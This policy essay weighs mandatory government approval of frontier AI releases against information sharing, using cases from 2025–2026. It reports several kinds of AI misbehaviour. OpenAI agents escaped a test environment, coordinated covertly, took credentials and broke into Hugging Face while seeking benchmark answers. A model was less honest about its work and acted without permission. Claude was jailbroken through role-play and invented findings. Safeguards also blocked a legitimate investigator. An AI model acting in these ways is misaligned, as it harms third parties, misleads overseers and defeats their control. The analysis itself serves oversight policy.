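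### Whether a statute would restrain officials

In early August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration about both episodes. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) quotes them as accepting that officials may have had real security concerns. The senators asked how officials decide that a model is a national security risk, which laws they rely on, which agencies decide and what a company can do about it. According to MeriTalk, they requested an answer within 30 days and urged the administration to work with Congress on a statute.

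The senators also warned that sudden restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said companies choose Chinese models mostly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, though he agreed that unpredictable policy makes the problem worse (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

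The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried about the government's power. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which endangers protected expression. It also argues that limits on government are as urgent as limits on the companies.

A statute could supply some of those limits. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, and that the directive did not meet that standard. Frazier and Rozenshtein had made a similar case in May, arguing that without formal review, officials would still get involved in releases through private channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

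The June directive is weak evidence for this view, because officials issued it under a statute. The export law has definitions and procedures, yet Lutnick stopped a release without giving reasons and lifted the controls before any judge could rule. A new law would restrain officials better only if it required a published standard, written reasons, a deadline and quick access to a court that can see secret evidence, all of which were missing in June.

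Opponents reply that a statute would make the power permanent. Officials who rely on informal pressure have a reason to settle, because a long ban on a leading American model would damage confidence in the whole industry and hurt them politically. A licensing office could hold up a model indefinitely by asking for more data, and few people outside the company would notice. Every later president would inherit the office, including one who wanted to punish a company for its politics.

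That danger is real, and it exists even without a new law. R Street warned that after June any administration could use export controls against any developer. That power has no expiry date either.

The case for a statute is therefore stronger if the statute also limits the government's existing powers. Congress could bar the Commerce Department from using export licenses to withdraw a model that had passed review, unless new evidence showed a specific danger. Otherwise, one office could approve a model and another could force it offline days later. Congress could also make the new power expire after a few years so that it would have to vote to renew it, although the lapses in the 2015 sharing law show how much uncertainty an expiry date can cause.

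## The case for required approval, premise by premise

A fair procedure would make required approval less dangerous, but Congress would still need a reason to require it. The idea is older than Mythos Preview. OpenAI openly called for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. That July, OpenAI also published *Frontier AI regulation*, which argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that it is hard to prevent a model's misuse or the spread of its abilities.

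The case for approval rests on five premises:

1. Some frontier models could cause severe harm if their developers released them.
2. That harm is hard to reverse after release.
3. Companies will sometimes release such a model, or withhold facts about it, against the public interest.
4. Government reviewers can detect the danger beforehand.
5. The harm prevented outweighs the delay and other costs.

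The premises have to be true of the same models. If reviewers could spot danger only in models that are easy to withdraw, required approval would add little. Required approval also has to do better than the voluntary review that already exists, so preventing a disaster counts in its favor only if voluntary review would not have prevented it.

### Some releases could cause severe harm

American bills on frontier AI usually define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS. Hackers have caused more than $1 billion in damage without AI. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world and cost about $10 billion by the White House's estimate. It relied partly on an exploit that had leaked from the NSA, and Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw three months before the attack.

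OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concludes that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write exploits for them with little human direction, if it has suitable tools and access. OpenAI rated this ability "Critical", a rating it had never given a model before. AISI's results support that assessment, since Astra took over the Zero Energy network in every completed run. This outside evidence matters because a developer might exaggerate its product's power to impress customers.

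No released model is publicly known to have caused damage on the scale the bills describe. Skeptics can fairly count this against the premise, because millions of people have used strong models for months. But developers released those models with safeguards, and often to selected customers first. The premise is only that some release could cause such harm, which is hard to deny in the case of hacking.

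### The harm is hard to reverse

A developer can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of the June 12 directive, but it can't recall weights it has published. Suppose attackers used a model to cause $20 million of damage a day. If the developer noticed and switched the model off after ten days, the damage would be about $200 million. If the weights were public and defenders needed 60 days to fix the flaws the attackers were exploiting, the damage would be $1.2 billion.

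Withdrawing a model after release does not stop the exploits it has already written from working on unpatched machines, and a competitor may have distilled the model by then. Withdrawal also gets harder as businesses come to depend on the model. Legion LegalTech sued the government 11 days after it lost access to Fable 5, and officials who expect such lawsuits may hesitate to act.

State legislators have mostly dropped shutdown requirements. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

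The premise is therefore strongest for open-weight models, but several of the best come from Chinese developers, who do not need American approval to release them. For hosted models, letting the government order a fast withdrawal would give some of the same protection without delaying every launch. Required approval adds the most protection when a model could do severe damage within days, before anyone knew to switch it off.

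### Companies will sometimes act against the public interest

A company can do this without bad faith, because it doesn't pay for all the harm its product might cause. Suppose launching a month early would earn a company $300 million but carry a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage to others. The expected damage is $500 million, more than the launch would earn. But if courts could collect only $10 billion before the company went bankrupt, its own expected loss would be $100 million, so it would gain by launching.

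Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of security standards, questioned whether self-regulation would be enough under competitive pressure. The companies' leaders seem to feel that pressure too. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI later argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, as summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

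On September 16, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations told Senate leaders that developers had not been "fully transparent" about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. They asked Congress to require independent audits and to let the government set binding safety standards. Their letter mentions the summer's incidents and whistleblowers but gives no details, so it is better evidence of lost trust than of what companies hid. The signatories did not ask Congress to require government approval of each release.

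Twelve days later, OpenAI confirmed that, because of safety concerns, it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

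This is evidence against the premise, because OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns and the company gave up a model more capable than its earlier ones. It had also announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that new safeguards would guide how fast it developed models.

But in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the *Journal*'s Zeff (2026) called it a rare case. The flaws would also have hurt OpenAI's customers, who don't want an agent that lies about its work. A model good at breaking into strangers' computers mostly hurts people who are not customers, so a developer has less commercial reason to hold it back. OpenAI also set its own standard for release. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject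 to oversight by a board committee.

It is harder to judge whether companies withhold facts, because outsiders can't see what is missing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate reason. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Congress and the public can't check the reasoning behind them. Government reviewers with a legal right of access could check that reasoning without making the details public.

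Access for outside evaluators is also part of the dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported the dismissals on October 2 and said some of the material in question may have gone to an outside safety organization. A week later, OpenAI said it had fired them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026).

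The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on making sure AI models can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

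The public facts are not enough to show who is right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer, and a company can enforce such a rule sincerely or as a pretext. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an outside evaluator. Requiring approval would not fix this by itself. A law that gave reviewers access and protected employees who spoke to them would address it more directly, even if the developer still decided whether to release the model.

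The premise holds if companies fail even occasionally, and their incentives make some failures likely. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues against a voluntary system on this ground, saying it cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Such a system also offers no protection if a cooperative company changes its mind.

### Reviewers can detect the danger

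The Just Security article argues that hacking is the ability best suited to required review because whether a model can exploit a real flaw is a relatively objective question. Reviewers would probably catch a large jump in hacking ability but miss some smaller ones, so the article is too optimistic in claiming that the June order has solved the measurement problem and left only a political choice.

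Reviewers would find other dangers harder to detect. The NSA's hacking benchmark, for example, would not have revealed that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived its users. Even close access may not settle a question. METR's researchers wrote that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it.

AI can't yet design the government's tests, so people will need to write them for some time. METR asked models to invent new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

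Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The successful ones had capable institutions, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and real penalties. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps. Congress can create penalties for AI developers by passing a law, but hiring staff and agreeing on standards will take longer.

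CSIS reports that California and New York each considered requiring outside testing but dropped the requirement from their final laws, while Illinois made such testing mandatory.

The evidence for this premise is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, where experts disagree more about what a test result means. This weakens the general case for approval because a biological disaster would be harder to reverse than most cyberattacks.

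### What a wait costs

Developers often complain that a few weeks is a long time in AI. One way to put a number on this is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete. Researchers first time skilled people on a set of tasks. For each model, they then fit a curve to its successes and failures, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

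*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *b* measures how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, since a model has a 50% chance of success when *t* = *h*.

In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the time horizon on largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 109.5 days. During a wait of *d* days it would grow by

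2^(*d*/109.5) − 1.

The table applies this to four waiting periods that officials or legislators have proposed. The last column uses a longer doubling time of seven months, which METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025.

| Wait | Where it comes from | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | Warner's S.5061 | 14% | 7% |
| 30 days | Maximum in the June order | 21% | 10% |
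| 45 days | Warner's other bill | 33% | 16% |
| 90 days | Maximum in the May draft order | 77% | 34% |

If the best models could complete a 27-hour task today, the best models 90 days from now could complete one of about 48 hours. With a 90-day wait, the public would always be using models from three months earlier. The gap would widen with each release only if the lost sales also slowed the development of the next model.

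These percentages measure how fast the field is advancing, not how much harm a delay causes. A model that can complete tasks that are 77% longer is not 77% more useful or 77% more dangerous. Someone who uses it to draft letters may not notice the difference, while a criminal may need only a small improvement to make an exploit work. The measure is also imprecise. In January METR's upper estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, and METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. Fast growth also strengthens the case for review, since each new model may be much more capable than the last one officials examined.

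Only the days after a model is ready to launch count as delay. If testers started 14 days before that point, a 21-day review would delay the release by a week, and growth during the wait would fall from 14% to less than 5%. If a 90-day review started 80 days early, growth during the wait would fall from 77% to about 7%. Some wait would remain because testers would have to repeat their main tests on the final version. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally cautious about new regulation but considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

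### When the benefits would exceed the costs

To weigh a delay against the harm it prevents, suppose the government reviews *N* models a year, at a cost of *C* each in delay and paperwork. Let *q* be the number of disasters a year that approval would prevent and voluntary review would not, and *H* the average damage from each. Approval is worth its cost if

*qH* > *NC*.

If developers submitted 20 models a year and each review cost society $100 million, the total would be $2 billion a year. If each disaster cost $1 billion, the amount in many of the bills, approval would have to prevent two a year to break even. If each cost $100 billion, it would have to prevent one every 50 years.

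The $100 million is an assumption, and nobody knows *q*. But the calculation shows that the case for approval depends mainly on rare, very large disasters. Mitch and colleagues reached a similar view about security rules. They thought strict government standards might be justified if officials believed AI could eventually cause catastrophes, and lighter arrangements might be enough if officials thought the risk was smaller.

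### What drug and aircraft approval show

Drug regulation offers some of the best evidence that approval can prevent a disaster. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Under the law at the time, it could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete, which restarted the clock. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it, even if no reviewer had objected.

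The FDA now aims to review most new drugs within ten months and priority drugs within six, not counting a two-month filing period for entirely new compounds. It still makes mistakes. In May 1999, after a six-month priority review, it approved the painkiller Vioxx, missing a danger that became clear only when more people took the drug for longer. A larger trial the next year found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, but Merck kept selling it until September 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

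The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes even longer, typically five to nine years, to certify a new type of airplane. Boeing applied in January 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of an older plane, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. Within about two years, two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers did not fully understand the change. The agency had also left much of the review to Boeing employees. An AI regulator could make similar mistakes by testing only an early version of a model or relying on an evaluator who answered to the developer.

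AI differs from drugs and aircraft in several ways that weaken the comparison. The Just Security article concedes that a drug is a single compound with a known formula, while a model's behavior depends on later training, its users and the systems it connects to. Aircraft engineers also have decades of data on how parts fail. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety arguments like those in aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI because new abilities emerge as models improve. Testers also have to predict what attackers will do with a model.

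Review time also matters more for AI than for aircraft or drugs. An airliner may fly for 30 years, and a drug company's patent makes up for some of the wait, but a leading AI model may be out of date within months. At the rate METR currently measures, the time horizon would grow almost sevenfold during a ten-month review, so an AI regulator could not simply copy the FDA's timetable.

One difference favors requiring approval for AI models. Patients and passengers accept some risk in return for a benefit, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. They can't protect themselves by choosing a safer product.

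### The main objections

Opponents say waiting for approval would keep the best tools from the people who fix software. This happened in June, when some of Anthropic's partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. But approval could apply only to public release, so that software makers and operators of critical infrastructure could use a model during the review, as selected partners may under the June order. A small water utility would probably not get this early access, but it might not lose much, because it usually relies on patches written by others.

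Competition with China is a more serious objection, and it was one of the reasons Trump gave for not signing the May order. If the leading closed models are four to seven months ahead of the best open-weight ones, as AISI's July estimate suggests, a 21-day wait equals 10% to 17% of that lead, and a 90-day wait equals 42% to 74%. But unless the law also covered internal use, American developers would lose less of their lead than that, because they could keep using the model for their own research during the review. A wait would also delay foreign companies that want to distill the model.

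A better version of the objection is that American approval cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model with the same abilities a few months later. If officials permanently blocked an American model, Americans would soon face the danger anyway, without the model that might help them defend against it. For hacking, then, approval mostly delays the danger, and the delay helps only if people patch their software in the meantime. This is a good reason to combine approval with a working system for sharing information about vulnerabilities.

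Required review could also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If a review takes $5 million of staff time, it costs a company with $5 billion in annual revenue 0.1% of that revenue, but it costs a start-up with $10 million half. Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches and expected government-enforced security standards to burden industry the most. They also warned that overly strict standards could create barriers for small firms. High thresholds for company size or computing power would exempt most start-ups but wouldn't help a company that had just crossed the threshold, so the government might have to do more of the testing at its own expense. OpenAI's early support for licensing could be a sign that big companies expect to benefit, though a company worried about its own technology would have supported it too.

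A president could use required approval to reward friends and punish critics, though export controls and private requests already allow that. Published criteria and deadlines would make favoritism easier to spot. If one company waited 20 days and a rival waited 80 for a similar model, judges and reporters could ask why. That safeguard would fail if the criteria stayed as secret as the June framework.

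Finally, approval could make people trust a dangerous model. Lorica points to the credit rating agencies, which took money from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis. He would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail. Government testers would not have the rating agencies' conflict of interest, but the public might still take their approval as a promise of safety.

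Congress could reduce this risk by keeping developers liable for harm after approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device protected its maker from many state lawsuits, because the device law expressly limited such suits. The drug law had no such limit, and a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court ruled that FDA approval did not protect a drug maker from a lawsuit over an inadequate warning. An AI law would need to say clearly that developers can still be sued after approval, because otherwise they could have less reason to look for dangers that the government's tests had missed.

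## What each approach would do in five cases

Whether required approval or information sharing would do more good depends on the danger, so this section applies both to five cases. The first four are real and the fifth is hypothetical. For this comparison, required approval covers every public release of a frontier model by a US developer, and extended information sharing gives AI companies the legal protection that banks and hospitals have. Neither system was in force in this form during the real cases, so every statement about what either would have done is an inference.

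### Flaws that people cannot patch fast enough

Mythos Preview found flaws faster than people could fix them. Anthropic reported that by May 22, it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The partners could fix their own products, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, but free software was a bigger problem.

Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. With outside security firms, it checked 1,752 of the flaws the model rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious. Anthropic told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. It still had another 827 to report, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

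That comes to about 1.7 patches a day since the April announcement, with 1,282 flaws still to fix. At that pace, maintainers would have patched 35 more during a 21-day wait for approval, or 150 during a 90-day wait. The pace would probably have risen, since many of the reports were new and maintainers customarily get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. But to clear the list in 90 days, they would have had to work more than eight times as fast.

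Required approval would have shown officials what the model could do and let them keep it off the market. Anthropic had already decided not to put it on the market, so approval would have mattered more if a less cautious company had built such a model first. Officials could also have read the unpublished reports and confirmed or corrected Anthropic's figures without helping attackers. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that the company expected people to trust it without details.

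Information sharing would have addressed the flaws directly. Anthropic was already reporting them to maintainers, so a government program would have helped most by supplying people to write and check patches. Business customers used one of Anthropic's less capable models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and they could work that quickly largely because they were fixing their own code. Sharing could not have delayed another developer's release of an equally capable model.

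### Misuse after release

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

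The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or trying a password. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, and a person needed only two to ten minutes to review the result and approve the next step. Claude also exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check everything.

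A review before release would probably not have prevented this. The hackers relied mostly on free, standard security tools, and Claude mainly ran them quickly and for a long time. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than any the hackers could have used, later failed all ten attempts at AISI's 32-step simulated attack. A rule that blocked only models able to complete that attack would probably have cleared the model the hackers used too. Testers might have noticed that role-play got past the safeguards and asked for a fix, but they would have had no further role after approving the model.

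Information sharing suits this case much better. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, and notified the authorities, industry partners and affected organizations. But it could see only what the hackers did with Claude. If AI companies had exchanged account details and internet addresses during those ten days, OpenAI and Google could have searched their own records for the same group. Anthropic has not said what it told its partners, so it may have arranged some of this privately. Its public report came about two months after the discovery and lists no addresses or file fingerprints that others could block.

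CNAS cites the case as a reason to bring AI companies into the sharing programs, because Anthropic's monitoring caught the attack. But sharing has a limit, since a company can warn others only after it notices the misuse and decides to tell them. In this case, some of the break-ins had succeeded by then. A banned group can also switch to an open-weight model on its own machines, where no developer monitors its use.

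### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that use tools to do tasks) escaped the isolated environment where their hacking skills were being tested and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Both companies have described the attack and agree on the main facts.

Hugging Face told the public first, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. The disclosure described an attack that an autonomous AI system carried out over a weekend. The system entered through a malicious dataset, took credentials and moved into several internal clusters. The company did not know who was behind the attack or which model they used. It closed the entry points, reported the attack to law enforcement, and found no sign of tampering with the public models its users download.

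OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible for the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of it to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with its safeguards reduced for the test. The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. They left messages for each other in an internal software service and found Hugging Face users' credentials on the open internet. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Most of them already had the right answer but wrongly inferred that the grader would also check how they had found it, and the attack did not improve their scores.

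The companies' early accounts could give different impressions of who caught the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI's August technical report dates that discovery to July 19, six days after the break-in and three days after Hugging Face announced it. By then, agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

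OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop it. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken over the software service. OpenAI fixed what it had found and resumed its hacking tests two days later.

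Required approval would not have covered most of this, because OpenAI never sought to release the main model. GPT-5.6 Sol's role is an even bigger problem for supporters of approval. Officials had cleared GPT-5.6 for release after weeks of testing, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, and agents running it joined the attack within days of its public launch. The clearance covered a product with its safeguards on, but OpenAI ran the test with them reduced. A review law would also lead to more tests like this one, so it would need rules on how testers contain a model.

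Information sharing helped, but late. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its investigation.

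A server name is an ordinary threat indicator. If Hugging Face knew it by July 16 and had sent it to a channel OpenAI was watching, OpenAI might have recognized its own agents up to four days sooner. It could then have stopped them before July 19, when they gained administrator access to one of its clusters. This would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents had already broken in between July 11 and July 13.

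Only OpenAI could have given an earlier warning. On July 6 it reported a flaw in the software service to the service's maker, JFrog, as a sharing program would have encouraged. That report helped with one flaw, but two days later the agents got out through another. Hugging Face needed to know that agents were escaping from tests and looking for answers online, and a voluntary program would not have required OpenAI to share that.

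OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to look for similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own runs and found three, according to Faegre Drinker. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed one too. Evidently, competitors can find an account of how a company lost control of its agents as useful as a list of malicious addresses.

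### An open-weight model from abroad

Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the agents had done. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. If officials required stronger safeguards for approval, models would block defenders' work more often, unless developers had already vetted those defenders for fuller access.

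On July 16, the day Hugging Face announced the attack, Moonshot AI released a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, as an online service. It planned to publish the weights by July 27. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models in the joint American and British test, but CAISI found that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. It scored 32% on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

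A second outside test had similar results. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model could keep track of a long attack and recover from failed attempts much better than earlier open-weight models, though it had no confirmed successes on the hardest tasks. Moonshot has since published the weights, as TechInformed reports. The 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so the model needs a server with several expensive chips. Criminals couldn't run it on a laptop, but they could rent a server.

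An American approval requirement could not have stopped Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3. Congress could forbid American cloud companies from hosting the model, but this would probably hurt American defenders more than foreign attackers. The testing part of a review is still useful. CAISI and its British partner learned what Kimi K3 could do before the weights came out, even though they had no power over Moonshot. Tests of American models also give defenders a few months to prepare before the same skills appear in a model that anyone can download.

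Information sharing could help organizations prepare during those months. CAISI's finding suggests that small organizations with weak defenses, such as clinics and town governments, are most at risk from Kimi K3. Few of them read test reports, but their ISACs could tell them which flaws to patch first. AI companies could also warn each other about attempts to copy their models, which might slow the development of Kimi K3's successors.

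Neither approach would reveal much about how people use the downloaded copies. Anthropic caught the spies in 2025 because they were using its servers. If they had run Kimi K3 on their own machines, the first sign would have come from a victim.

### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose an American developer trains a model that could guide someone with modest laboratory experience through making a dangerous virus and diagnose failed steps. The developer plans to offer the model online with a classifier that blocks dangerous requests.

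The case for approval is strongest here, because the human body can't be patched the way software can. Reviewers who found the danger could withhold approval until the safeguards were stronger, or limit the full version to vetted laboratories. But the review would have to be designed for this purpose, and the one in the June order is not. Reviewers could also misjudge a model, and approval would not protect the weights from theft.

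Information sharing does less for this danger, but it still helps. Suppose the classifier lets through one dangerous request in 1,000 and each attempt is independent. Someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the developer banned people after ten attempts, the chance would fall to 1%. But if five companies had equally good classifiers and did not warn each other about banned users, the same person could make ten attempts at each, raising the chance to about 5%.

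One answer is far from enough to make a weapon. A warning between companies would remove most of the extra risk in this example, although a determined person can open new accounts. A company could also send the warning to the police and to companies that make DNA to order, which could look more closely at the customer's purchases. The 2015 sharing law does not protect such warnings, so Congress would have to add that protection.

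### Use inside the companies

Government approval applies once, at release, to companies that American law can reach. Information sharing continues as long as companies choose to take part, but it mostly concerns cyber threats. Neither approach governs what a developer does with a model internally.

Researchers identified this gap well before the Hugging Face incident. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) predicted that the companies building the most advanced systems would be the first to use them. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argued in October that safeguards must cover risky internal use as well as public releases.

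State laws only partly cover internal use. California requires large developers to send the state a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A quarterly summary would have been too slow to help Hugging Face. The state has a faster rule for critical safety incidents, but Mission Local reports that a state official told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

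The reason is the definition of a reportable incident, which California shares with New York and Illinois. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents certainly got around controls. It is less clear that they deceived anyone, or that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often need a report to answer such questions, so a law should not make reporting depend on the answers.

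Europe has a similar problem. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing of models that are not on the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the law applies when a model escapes from a closed test. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, but Herbosch (2026) warned in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that future incidents might not be reportable.

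A reporting duty also depends on the company noticing the incident. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that OpenAI's monitoring missed the takeover and outside researchers discovered it.

*Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks existing cyber laws are probably enough. His opinion deserves attention because his company was the victim. But the main federal hacking law targets people who intentionally break into computers, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to do so. A lawsuit could make OpenAI pay for the damage, which would give developers a reason to be careful, but it would give the next victim no warning. OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen its law.

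Requiring consent for every internal use would be impractical, because a developer trains and tests many versions of a model that it never releases. Regular supervision would work better. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reports on nonpublic models. METR has argued that such reports would save time and remove the pressure to rush an assessment before a launch. For serious incidents, a company could send a short notice immediately and the details once the situation was under control. The law could also set minimum conditions for testing the most capable models, such as live monitoring and a person with the authority to stop a test. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

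The legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws have asked developers to act sooner. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes an agreement to pace the development of more powerful models, with outside parties checking that companies comply. Such an agreement could cover models that are never released to the public, but only at companies that signed it.

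### How the two could work together

Suppose a developer submits a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Testers could use it to search the software that hospitals, banks and utilities depend on most, and pass each confirmed flaw to the clearinghouse the same day. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. At that speed, maintainers would patch a flaw reported in the first week of a 21-day review before the review ended. The average probably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, so many flaws would take longer. Officials could make release depend on fixing only the few most dangerous flaws, since waiting for every patch could take years.

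After release, reports of misuse could start a new review. If a developer caught another espionage campaign, it would send the attackers' addresses and methods to their targets and to other AI companies. It would also tell the review office, which could check whether the same methods still worked and ask for better safeguards. A jailbreak that worked on many kinds of request, or a new tool that made the model much better at hacking, could also start a new review. This second review should cover only what had changed, or developers would not know whether they could keep a product on the market.

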